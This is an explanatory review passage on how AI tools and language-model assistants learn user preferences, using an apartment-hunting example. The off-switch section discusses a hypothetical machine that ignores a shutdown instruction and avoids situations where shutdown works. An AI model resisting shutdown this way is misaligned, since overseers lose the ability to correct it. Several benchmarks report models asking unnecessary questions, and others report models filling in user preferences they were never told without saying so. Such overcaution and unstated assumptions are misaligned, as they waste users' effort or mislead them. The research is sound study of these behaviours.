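Users can give a criterion almost no attention even when it is on the tool's list. Merker, Walker and Bobu studied this problem with robots that learn from demonstrations (*Asking Smarter Questions*, 2026). Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might carefully avoid a laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. A robot that assumes the demonstrations reflect everything the person cares about may conclude that distance from people doesn't matter.

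Their method first sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It does this with an earlier technique, which looks for patterns in the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify irrelevant features. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which they prefer, choosing the pairs by information gain. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the questions tend to be about them. The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on those.

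Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying either a kitchen utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four distracting objects, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the features that mattered. The main baseline was standard preference learning, which starts with everything the demonstrations seem to show. Other baselines used random questions, used questions about the neglected features without discarding the misleading evidence, or corrected only the irrelevant features.

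The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the movements it preferred. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new method beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the improvement seems to come from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected ones. But if the robot wrongly classifies a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good evidence and starts from a worse position.

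Telling people what to focus on had mixed results in simulation. With one neglected feature, it helped at first, but performance then declined as the robot asked more questions. The answers showed how the person felt about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting point and the explanations significantly improved what the robot had learned after ten questions, and they worked better together. People also found the questions easier with explanations, but they didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had mentioned.

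The researchers told participants which four objectives to follow and gave the robot the correct classification of the features, so the study had a more limited aim than discovering what people want. Merker and colleagues also assume that the robot has a list of candidate features. The method could therefore help an apartment tool that has dryness scores when the user forgot about damp, but not a tool that has no information about damp.

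### Finding criteria that nobody listed

The simplest approach is to ask an open question, such as "Is there anything else that would make you turn down an apartment?" This takes the user little effort, but it depends on what they remember. Someone who has never lived in a damp apartment may not think to mention damp.

Showing the user a specific option can help them notice concerns the tool never asked about. The tool's current favourite is a good option to show because it already does well on the criteria in the model, so a complaint about it is more likely to involve a missing criterion. If the tool shows photos of B and the user points out mould in the bathroom, the tool has found a new criterion. This works only if the photos show the mould, so the user will have to visit to judge some criteria.

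The tool can also look for answers that its model can't explain. If the user visits all four apartments and says they prefer D to B, no weights on the three listed criteria can account for it. The user may have made a mistake, or they may like noise or high rent, but a missing criterion is more likely. The tool should then ask what D has that B lacks. As with the earlier checks on the model's form, the designer has to reserve a question for this purpose, such as "B or D?"

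Users can also define criteria of their own. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, give the example of a "safe" car. A parent might mean one with child restraints and airbags, while someone who drives fast might mean one with good brakes and roll bars. Their tool treats the user's definition as an unknown rule based on attributes in the catalogue. It learns about the rule by asking whether particular cars count as safe. A car's utility is then

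u(x) = (value of its catalogue attributes) + (bonus if x meets the user's definition).

The tool calculates maximum regret over every utility function and every definition that fit the answers so far, so it can stop asking questions before it has the full definition. Suppose the user's answers show that a safe car must have side airbags, and no car in their price range has them. The rest of the definition then doesn't matter. Asking for the whole definition first would waste questions, and so would asking about all the user's trade-offs before finding out what "safe" means to them.

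An apartment hunter could ask for a "healthy" home in the same way, and the tool could learn that they mean one above ground level with good ventilation. This works only if the catalogue lists floor level and ventilation. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that some features, such as how attractive something looks, may be impossible to define from catalogue attributes. They suggest that data from other users would suit these features better.

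After finding a new criterion, the tool needs a score on it for every apartment and has to reconsider the user's earlier answers. The answer "B over C" is still useful if the user was comparing only the listed scores. If they had already visited both apartments, the damp may also have affected their answer, so the tool should interpret it using a model that includes dryness.

### Will an uncertain assistant let the user stop it?

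A designer could build an assistant that lets the user stop it when something is wrong, instead of trying to list every criterion in advance. Researchers study this using assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version in which the machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to stop it.

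Let U be the value of the action to the person, with zero for switching off. If the person always stops harmful actions and allows good ones, the machine gains the following by waiting for their decision:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The benefit of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. For example, suppose an assistant believes that signing the lease on B has a 90% chance of being worth 2 points to the user and a 10% chance of setting them back 10. Signing immediately has an expected value of 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. If the assistant waits, the user will stop it in the bad case, so the expected value is 1.8. Waiting is better by 1 point, even though the assistant is 90% sure that signing is right.

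Waiting has no advantage when the assistant is certain that signing is good. If it also believes that users mistakenly stop 5% of good actions, waiting is worth 1.9 points and signing immediately is worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think ignoring a person can sometimes be right, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The argument for deference therefore depends on both the machine's uncertainty and the person's ability to choose well.

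A missing criterion can make the assistant certain when the user most needs it to be uncertain. After the user answers "C over A" and "B over C", every utility function in the apartment tool's model ranks B first, so an assistant that relies on this model has no reason to wait before signing. If the user then smells the damp and objects, none of those utility functions can explain the objection, and the assistant may treat it as a mistake.

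*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection with a numerical example. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the formal name for an assistance game. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the machine's reward function, which makes the risky action look good in both cases. In 5% of cases, the machine has the error and the risky action is harmful. The machine then takes the action and ignores an instruction to shut down, because nothing it could learn about the person would change its conclusion. These cases reduce the expected result by 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the person could gain at most.

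*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether such machines should treat a shutdown instruction as evidence about what the person wants. Defenders can say that Carey's machine should have allowed for errors in its own reward function. Carey replies that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

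Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown instruction even when much of their design is wrong, for example because one small, verified component enforces it. In the numerical example, building in obedience raises the expected result to 0.9 if the person recommends the safe action and uses the shutdown instruction when needed. But the faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the shutdown instruction works if it can. A rule against signing a lease without permission has the same weakness if the assistant can still pay a deposit that commits the user to the apartment.

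## Do AI assistants notice when they know too little about what a user wants?

When the apartment hunter says they prefer B to C, the tools described so far add an arrow to a graph or remove some weights from a set. An assistant built on a language model usually keeps the sentence itself. Its model of the user is text, such as the current conversation, notes from earlier ones, or a log of what the user has booked and bought. The text doesn't list the completions that are still possible, so the assistant has to work out from the wording whether it knows enough to choose.

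### Preferences stored as text

Text can record information that most of the earlier models can't, and nobody has to decide in advance which criteria matter. A user can say that they can't compare two apartments, that they chose B only because of a deadline, or that they once lived somewhere damp and never want to again.

But text is imprecise, and summarising it can introduce errors. Suppose the assistant saves the answer "B over C" as the note "cares most about a short commute". If utility is a weighted sum, the answer shows only that the commute has at least 40% of the weight. Someone with weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.42 for commute and 0.08 for quiet would give the same answer, although rent matters most to them and A is their best apartment. Had the assistant saved the set of weights compatible with the answer, that set would include theirs, but an assistant that reads the note a week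 later has little reason to suggest A. The note also leaves out that the user was commuting every day when they answered.

Two early projects approached this problem differently. GATE (generative active task elicitation, 2023) had a language model interview users in free text and then predict their preferences from the transcript. OPEN (2024) added an explicit Bayesian model. The language model proposed features that might matter and worded the questions, while the Bayesian model tracked the probable weights on those features and chose informative comparisons. OPEN therefore keeps a record of what is still uncertain, whereas the assistants in the tests below have only text to go on.

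### Assumptions that models don't mention

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models recognise when a question about someone's preferences has no answer. They gave four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) lists of preferences and asked questions about them, only some of which could be answered from the lists. A model got credit on the unanswerable questions only if it indicated that the answer was unknown.

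The gap was widest when the models had to compare bundles of items. Suppose a company ranks four apartments, from best to worst, as B, C, A, D and wants to rent two of them for its staff. B and C together are better than A and D. But the ranking doesn't determine whether B and D are better than C and A, because B is the best apartment and D is the worst.

When one bundle was better item by item, the models were right every time in 11 of 12 combinations of model and preference type, and 85% of the time in the other. When neither bundle was better in this way, no model recognised this more than 20% of the time. In at least 80% of cases, the models chose whichever bundle contained the highest-ranked item, which is called a lexicographic rule. They even preferred one highly ranked item to a bundle of 20 items ranked below it.

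A lexicographic guess might be reasonable if the assistant told the user about it, but the models rarely did. Giving them credit for answers that stated the assumption raised the best model's score to only 23%. When Hosseini and colleagues rewrote the lists as stories about someone choosing between dishes such as pizza and sushi, the two models they retested still recognised almost none of the unanswerable comparisons.

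The models also filled in missing parts of rankings. When the researchers asked them to rank four items, two of which weren't on the person's list, they should have ranked only the two that were. Three of the models never did this, and Gemini did it at most 20% of the time. On related questions, Gemini sometimes completed a list by adding the missing items in alphabetical order.

The partial-order test is closest to the comparison graphs described earlier. Each model was given up to 150 statements of the form "X is preferred to Y" about 100 items, and then had to identify which of two items the person preferred. The question can be answered only if a chain of statements connects the two items, and the chains in the answerable questions were long. The table shows accuracy with 150 statements, for free-form answers and for a multiple-choice format that included "not enough information".

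| Model | Answerable, free-form | Unanswerable, free-form | Answerable, multiple choice | Unanswerable, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 got its 97% by searching for a chain, stopping early and declaring the items incomparable, which was correct when there was no chain. It found the shortest chains every time, but the 97% doesn't show that it can tell when it lacks information. Claude found every chain but gave an answer even when there was none. Adding a "not enough information" option fixed that, but Claude then chose the option for two thirds of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Only Gemini did well in the multiple-choice format both when there was a chain and when there wasn't.

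When Claude answered an unanswerable question, it usually compared how many items each option beat or lost to. In the apartment graph before the first query, this method would rank B above A, because B beats D and A beats nothing. But a user who cares mostly about rent would choose A.

Warnings in the prompt didn't solve the problem. When Hosseini and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that preferences may not entail an answer and that it shouldn't assume one, its accuracy on unanswerable bundle questions rose from 0% to 80%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 100% to 43%. Worked examples helped some models a great deal, but only on the type of question the examples showed. Claude recognised 97% of questions about unlisted items after seeing examples of such questions, and none after seeing examples about bundles.

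Letting the models write code eliminated the errors that came from long lists. But their answers to unanswerable bundle and ranking questions were all wrong, because they wrote their assumptions into the programs.

### Asking when the answer can't change the choice

Recognising a gap is only part of the problem, because many gaps don't affect the decision. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models can tell the difference. Their rule has three parts:

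- If some option is acceptable under every possibility, the assistant should act.
- If each possibility has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable under all of them, it should ask.
- If no option meets the user's requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

The first part is the same idea as recommending a necessary winner. The third part covers cases where asking about preferences can't help. For example, if no apartment costs under $1,000 and is within 20 minutes of work, the user has to relax one of those limits.

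In one group of tasks, four people choosing a shared apartment each rank four options. The winner is the apartment whose lowest ranking from any resident is highest. With complete rankings, one apartment wins because nobody ranks it below third. One task hides whether a particular resident ranks that apartment second or third. It wins either way, so the assistant should choose it without asking. The matching task hides whether the same resident ranks it third or last. If it is last, a different apartment wins, so the assistant should ask first.

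Other pairs of tasks vary the rule for combining the residents' rankings, or the limits on rent and commute. The full test had 4,320 tasks about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching people from two groups. Acting was the right choice in half of them. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model got both tasks in a pair right, because a model that never acted could get half the individual tasks right but none of the pairs.

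| Model | Correct decisions | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.57% | 85.56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.50% | 83.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.25% | 76.39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.54% | 70.37% |

GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on tasks where it should have acted. It got 14% of those tasks wrong, compared with under 1% of the tasks where it needed to intervene by asking or proposing a change. Claude made 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted. Gemini's errors were less one-sided. It intervened unnecessarily in 11% of the tasks where it should have acted and failed to intervene in about 6% of the others.

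Claude asked one unnecessary question in a task about scheduling a meeting. The task didn't say whether one participant preferred the third or fourth time slot, and Claude asked, although the second slot was optimal either way. The answer did affect the full set of best options, because the fourth slot would tie with the second if the participant preferred it to the third.

A simpler test suggests that an assistant may ask a question just because there are several good options. Li and colleagues gave Claude a full list of acceptable options for each possibility, so it only had to check whether any option appeared in every list. It was right in 451 of 480 cases. All 29 errors were in a group of 30 tasks where several options appeared in every list, and each time Claude asked about preferences instead of picking one. A person with several equally acceptable options might like to be asked, but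 the question is unnecessary under the test's rule.

The scoring treats an unnecessary question and an unjustified action as equally bad. In practice, an extra question may take the user a few seconds, while the user could be stuck in the wrong apartment for a year. The rule also differs from minimax regret, because it requires a question even if one option would be almost as good as the best whatever the user's preferences turn out to be. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply this rule, but the rule may not be the best policy for a particular user.

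### How the response format changes the decision

The original prompts listed the possible decisions but were vague about what else to include. GPT-6 Astra correctly proposed a change in all 720 tasks that required one, but all 720 of those responses failed the full check because the required field for the final choice was missing or blank. Its score was 51% when only responses that passed every check were counted, which largely reflects the unclear instructions.

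Li and colleagues then retested three of the models on half of the tasks under three conditions. The first used the original prompt, the second specified exactly what each type of response must contain, and the third also required the model to give evidence for its decision. For example, if a preference was missing, the model had to name an acceptable option for each possible answer.

| Model | Correct pairs, original prompt | With explicit requirements | With explicit requirements and evidence |
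|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |

Clearer instructions also raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's responses that passed every check from 51% to 94%, which is unsurprising. The improvement in the decisions is more interesting, because the prompts described the same problems and offered the same choices. However, explicit requirements slightly lowered Astra's accuracy on tasks about limits, and the evidence requirement then raised it above its original level.

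The effect was larger in a separate set of tasks designed so that superficial clues couldn't distinguish the two halves of a pair. Among pairs with a missing preference, Astra got both halves right 44% of the time with the original prompts and 98% with explicit requirements. Reminding the models that they could ask questions or propose changes made little difference once the requirements were explicit.

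The evidence requirement makes the model check whether one option works in every completion of the user's preferences, as the earlier tools do automatically. This is manageable here because each task with a missing preference has only two completions. A real user's preferences could have thousands, and an assistant would need software or a well-chosen sample to cover them.

### Why the two studies find opposite errors

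Hosseini and colleagues found models that gave definite answers when they had too little information, while Li and colleagues found models that asked questions when they could have acted. This is partly because the tasks differ. In Hosseini and colleagues' tasks, any definite answer is wrong when the ranking doesn't determine which bundle someone prefers. But in half of Li and colleagues' tasks with a missing preference, the assistant can choose correctly without it.

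The prompts also differ. When a preference is missing, Li and colleagues tell the model which comparison is missing, warn that the missing comparison isn't a tie, and ask whether the choice is already justified. The model doesn't have to notice the gap, only to work out whether it matters. Only one of the four responses it can choose from is to act. Hosseini and colleagues' basic prompts give no hint that information might be missing. When the researchers added such hints, some models withheld answers they had previously got right, which is the kind of error that Li and colleagues found.

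Newer models may also be more likely to ask, but age can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which was tested in both studies, erred in both directions. It recognised none of the incomparable bundles in Hosseini and colleagues' main comparison. In an earlier, smaller version of Li and colleagues' test, it intervened in both halves of 44% of the pairs that varied the rule for combining preferences, although it should have acted in one half of each. Calling a model overconfident or overcautious therefore makes little sense without specifying the task and the prompt.

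### Inferring preferences from past behaviour

An assistant with access to someone's phone can sometimes find an answer without asking. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations show which restaurant they mean, but not how many people are coming this time. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when to look up a missing detail and when to ask the user for it. Its 130 tasks ran on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a history of 3,051 events from one fictional person's life. A language model played the user and answered only what the agent asked.

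The agents usually completed the basic operation, such as making a reservation, but often got the details wrong. In the table, a task counts as a success only if the agent got everything right. The second-to-last column shows how many of the details known only to the user the agent asked about. The last column shows how many of the agent's requests were for a new detail of this kind.

| Agent | Full success | Operations completed | Details from history correct | Details only the user knew correct | Necessary details requested | Requests that were necessary |
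|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
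| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Every agent asked the user too few questions. Claude Opus 5 contacted the user about once every three tasks, although nearly three fifths of the tasks included something only the user could tell it. Some agents seem to have made lucky guesses. Kimi K3 asked for 16% of the necessary details but satisfied 39% of the criteria that depended on them. The two percentages are averaged differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest some luck.

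A general habit of asking too much or too little doesn't easily explain these results. Claude Sonnet 5 asked unnecessary questions in Li and colleagues' tasks, where the prompt identified the missing information, but here it requested only a quarter of what it needed. An agent making a booking can keep tapping through screens without checking whether it has the information it needs. When Ning and colleagues added a separate step for clarifying questions, agents requested more of the necessary details and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary.

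Past behaviour can also be a poor guide to what someone wants now. In 34 of the tasks, the history is misleading or the usual choice is unavailable. A user who normally takes cheap rides might ask for a premium one for a special trip. Another might have booked mostly window seats over the years but only aisle seats in recent months, so an agent that counts past choices would pick the window, while one that follows the trend would pick the aisle. If the usual option is unavailable, the agent has to tell the user and either find an acceptable substitute or stop.

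The histories in iPrefBench are tidier than real ones because the designers changed the data to make a preference clear when the evidence for it was weak or mixed. Real users, by contrast, may have booked window seats only because no aisle seats were left. Agents in the test also get the original record of events, whereas an assistant that relies on saved notes may be using a note that already contains a wrong inference, as "cares most about a short commute" did.

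### Preferences that change during the conversation

A user may also change their mind while the assistant is helping them. *ACCORD* (2026) tests five language models on 200 simulated shopping and travel tasks with four kinds of preference:

- The user has a firm requirement but doesn't mention it until asked.
- The user has a preference but would accept something else with less satisfaction.
- The user wants something unavailable and will settle for an alternative once they find out.
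- The user doesn't know they want something until the assistant mentions it.

Someone shopping for running shoes, for instance, might never have heard of carbon-fibre plates but decide they want them after the agent shows them a pair of shoes with plates. Asking about preferences beforehand can't reveal this, so the agent has to show the user relevant options. Similarly, photos of apartment B could make the user realise that they care about damp.

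Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it satisfied all of the user's preferences less than 30% of the time. This standard is strict: an agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of six preferences would meet all six only 26% of the time. The models could handle preferences the user simply hadn't mentioned, but they had the most trouble with unavailable options and with preferences that arose during the conversation.

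The researchers also tried a prompt that made the models reason about their uncertainty and decide at every step whether to ask or act. This didn't improve the results and barely changed what the models did. Li and colleagues found that requiring evidence helps, but their tasks came with a short list of possibilities to check. A shopping agent has to think of the possibilities itself, and reasoning about uncertainty is less useful if the agent never thinks of the one that matters.

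### Training models to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, described earlier, estimates the value of a question through prompting alone. Other researchers have tried to train models to make this judgement. They usually score questions by hiding information stored in the training program from the model and rewarding the model for recovering it.

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started with written profiles of people's tastes in films. Their method works backwards:

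1. A language model sorts the facts in a profile from general to specific, such as from favourite genres to favourite directors.
2. It writes a question that would reveal each fact.
3. The program deletes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty.
4. At each stage, a smaller model learns to produce the question that would restore the fact just deleted.

The process resembles how image generators learn to remove noise from a picture. After training, the model starts with broad questions and gradually gets more specific, and it reconstructs profiles better than before.

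But the user may not need a complete profile. Someone who has already ruled out every musical on offer gains nothing from a question about their favourite composer. Like a tool that tries to complete a full ranking, a model that learns to fill in profiles can ask about preferences that don't affect the user's choice.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, connect the reward more closely to the result. They train an assistant that asks questions before writing a description for an image generator. A language model splits a detailed description of a picture into separate details and gives each a weight for how much it is likely to matter. The program hides some of them, favouring those with high weights, and turns the rest into an ordinary short request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full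 description, and then writes its own version. Its score is

recovered utility = (total weight of the hidden details it recovered) ÷ (total weight of all the hidden details).

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue. The hidden details are the wood of the table (weight 0.6), the food (0.3) and the colour of the curtains (0.1). If the assistant can ask only one question, asking about the table recovers 60% of the missing utility, while asking about the curtains recovers only 10%.

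The assistant also has to decide when to stop, so after each answer the same model chooses whether to ask another question or write the description. Some simulated users run out of patience, and the assistant isn't told how many questions they will tolerate. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, by having it attempt each task several times and reinforcing the attempts that recovered more. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match a reference image more closely than the original model did, while asking fewer questions.

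This is good evidence that training with simulated users can improve an assistant's questions to real people, but weaker evidence that the assistant learned which details matter most. Scores that used the importance weights had a correlation of at least 0.985 with scores that treated every hidden detail equally, so it is hard to tell whether the assistant was asking about important details or just any details. The participants were also trying to match a picture in front of them, which is easier than working out what they want.

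The simulated users have the same limitation. Pranav M R and colleagues' simulated user has a complete description to consult, so the assistant always has a right answer to find. In Montazeralghaem and colleagues' method, the simulated user says "I don't know" about anything the profile doesn't mention, and the researchers assume this means the user has no specific preference. A real apartment hunter who gives that answer about B and C may have a strong preference they haven't worked out yet, or may be unable to compare the two. An assistant trained on these conversations would get no practice at telling the difference.

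## Do the questions help people decide better?

In a simulation, the researcher writes the user's utility function, so the program can calculate exactly how much worse off a bad recommendation leaves the user. Nobody has that function for a real person. If the tool recommends B and the apartment hunter takes it, B may be the best apartment for them, or they may have trusted the tool. Researchers who work with real users need a substitute for the true preference, and the usual substitutes are all imperfect.

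### Judging a recommendation without knowing the right answer

The most thorough test is to have the user rank every option afterwards and check where the tool's recommendation falls in that ranking. The apartment hunter could rank four apartments in a few minutes, but few people would rank 100. A ranking doesn't show how much worse the second choice is than the first, and it can contain mistakes like any other set of answers. If the user ranks the apartments from listings that don't mention damp, the ranking won't reflect damp either.

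A quicker test is to have the user pick an option with the tool, then look through the whole list and either keep that choice or swap it for something better. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, use this test to measure "decision accuracy", the share of people who find their most preferred option with the tool. The measure doesn't distinguish a user who narrowly missed the best apartment from one who chose a terrible apartment.

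The switching test may also overstate how good people's choices are, because people become attached to what they have. In an experiment that Boutilier describes in *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of course slides, people who had received a coffee mug wanted a median of $5.79 to sell it, while buyers offered a median of $2.25. A similar reluctance could make someone stand by a poor choice of apartment, even though they picked it only ten minutes ago and don't own it.

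Satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect but probably the weakest, because a user who never saw a better apartment has no reason to be dissatisfied. In a study by Viappiani and colleagues, participants liked two versions of a search tool about equally, with an average rating of 4.1 out of 5, although they seem to have made better choices with one of them.

### Real apartment hunters

Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, took minimax regret from simulations to real users. UTPref helps students find rental accommodation. It keeps an incomplete model of the student's utility function and uses minimax regret to choose what to recommend. The study involved 40 users and addressed three questions that simulated users can't settle:

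- Do people end up with the best apartment, or nearly the best?
- Do they understand and accept a rule that guards against the worst case?
- Do queries that follow the theory strictly produce a more accurate model?

The last question arises because UTPref lets criteria interact. It adds up utilities for small groups of criteria, which can overlap. Suppose one group is commute and quiet, and another is quiet and rent. Boutilier's slides explain that nobody can work out the utilities for one group in isolation, because different sets of numbers can produce the same totals. A valid query therefore holds the neighbouring criteria fixed: "If the rent were the same, would you rather have a short commute and a noisy street, or a long commute and a quiet one?" Without the opening condition, some people, unlike simulated users, might assume that the quiet apartment costs more and answer a different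 question.

Viappiani and colleagues also worked with students looking for housing, but their tool, FlatFinder, asks no questions. The student enters a few preferences, such as a rent below 600 Swiss francs with an importance of 4 out of 5. FlatFinder then shows six apartments, and the student responds by adding, changing or removing preferences, a method called example critiquing.

The researchers avoided direct questions partly because the answers can be misleading. In their example, a student wants somewhere unfurnished and doesn't care whether it is a studio or an apartment. If the tool asks which type they prefer, they may say "apartment" because apartments are more likely to be unfurnished. The tool would then record a preference the student doesn't have and pass over the unfurnished studio that suits them best.

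But people who volunteer their preferences can only react to what they see. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may be shown only 3-kilogram machines and never think about weight. One version of FlatFinder therefore replaced three of the six apartments with suggestions, which weren't the best match for the stated preferences but would rank first if the student turned out to care about something else.

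Suppose a student has asked only for low rent. A studio for 600 francs is unfurnished and five minutes from the university, but two furnished rooms are cheaper. The tool assumes a 50% chance that the student has an unstated preference about each of three things: the type of housing, the distance and the furniture. If such a preference exists, the chance that it favours the studio over both rooms is 0.5 for type, 0.2 for distance and 0.5 for furniture. The chance that at least one of them would put the studio first is

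1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49.

No other apartment in the example scores higher, so the tool suggests the studio.

### What the suggestions achieved

The researchers first put FlatFinder on a public website and collected logs from 63 active users, who were students looking for real housing in the winter of 2004–2005. Students who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences as they searched, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't (p = 0.002, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if suggestions made no difference). Both groups went through about three rounds of critiquing. The researchers couldn't interview the students, so they couldn't tell from the logs whether the suggestions led to better homes.

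The logs also show that simulations can overstate how well suggestions draw out preferences. In one simulation with 100 options, the same kind of suggestion uncovered 96% of the users' preferences. Each simulated user had nine preferences and revealed one whenever a suggestion made it relevant. The real students finished with an average of only 3.7 stated preferences, even with suggestions. Some may have had no more to state, but others probably didn't mention things that mattered to them.

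Viappiani and colleagues measured decision accuracy in a supervised study of 40 students. Each student used both versions of FlatFinder, with half starting on each, and then reviewed all 100 apartments to identify the best one.

| Order | Accuracy after the first version | Accuracy after the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

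The rise from 45% to 80% is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but those students were also searching for the second time. The other group did no better on its second search, which suggests that practice wasn't the cause. However, that group had less room to improve and was moving to the weaker version. Comparing only the first searches, 45% against 72%, rules out practice, but with 20 students in each group the gap could still be due to chance.

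The suggestions seem to have worked partly by getting students to state more preferences. Among students who missed their best apartment in the first search, 83% of those who stated more preferences in the second search found it, compared with 45% of those who didn't. Students also chose apartments that cost about 7% more when they had suggestions. The researchers treat this as a sign of confidence in the choice, though the suggestions may simply have led students to spend more.

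Example critiquing also led to more accurate decisions than the ordinary search form, in which users fill in fields and get back a list. *Evaluating Preference-based Search Tools* reports a user study in which critiquing achieved almost three times the decision accuracy of form-filling for slightly more effort. Viappiani and colleagues recommend critiquing for people who don't know the options well and aren't risking a lot of money. They expect question-based methods to do better for very important decisions, where people understand their own preferences, but their study didn't compare the two approaches.

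Decisions made on behalf of other people are harder to evaluate. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, developed a way to choose queries with public policy in mind, such as how to allocate kidneys for transplant or housing for people experiencing homelessness. An official can't look through every possible policy in an hour and pick the best, as the students did with apartments. The official's satisfaction is also poor evidence that the policy is good for the people waiting for a home.

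### How questions affect checking

Questions can improve a recommendation and also change how carefully the user examines it. Zheng and colleagues studied the second effect in *Is That Clear?*, an online experiment with 180 people. Half of the participants received an assistant's answer straight away, and the other half answered two clarifying questions first.

Everyone worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, planning a trip to New York or finding an apartment in Chicago. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the scenario left open. The apartment scenario looked like this:

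| Part | Requirement | Possible question | Error in the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment | Rent, heat and hot water cost at most $1,550 a month | More room, or a shorter ride home? | Rent is $1,490, plus $105 for heat and hot water |
| Lease | Deposit is at most one month's rent | Move in soon, or later for less money? | Deposit is two months' rent |
| Viewing | Within the next seven days | Weeknight or Saturday morning? | Viewing is nine days away |

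The assistant asked about two of the three parts. Each participant got one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. For people who had answered questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. The faulty answers still followed the preferences people had just given. For example, someone who wanted more room was offered a large apartment, but its rent of $1,595 a month broke a requirement. Participants could find the errors without outside knowledge because the requirements stayed on screen beside the answer.

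The assistant's answers were scripted. Language models had written 72 paragraphs in advance, two researchers had checked them all, and the program combined three for each answer. This kept the answers similar in length and style and let the researchers know where every error was. For people who hadn't answered clarifying questions, the program chose between the two preferences at random, so people who had answered them did get recommendations that suited them better.

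After reading an answer, participants could accept it unchanged or mark the parts they wanted changed and write a request.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | 0.024 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | 0.003 |
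| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | 0.22 |
| Errors that people named in a request | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Errors that people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |

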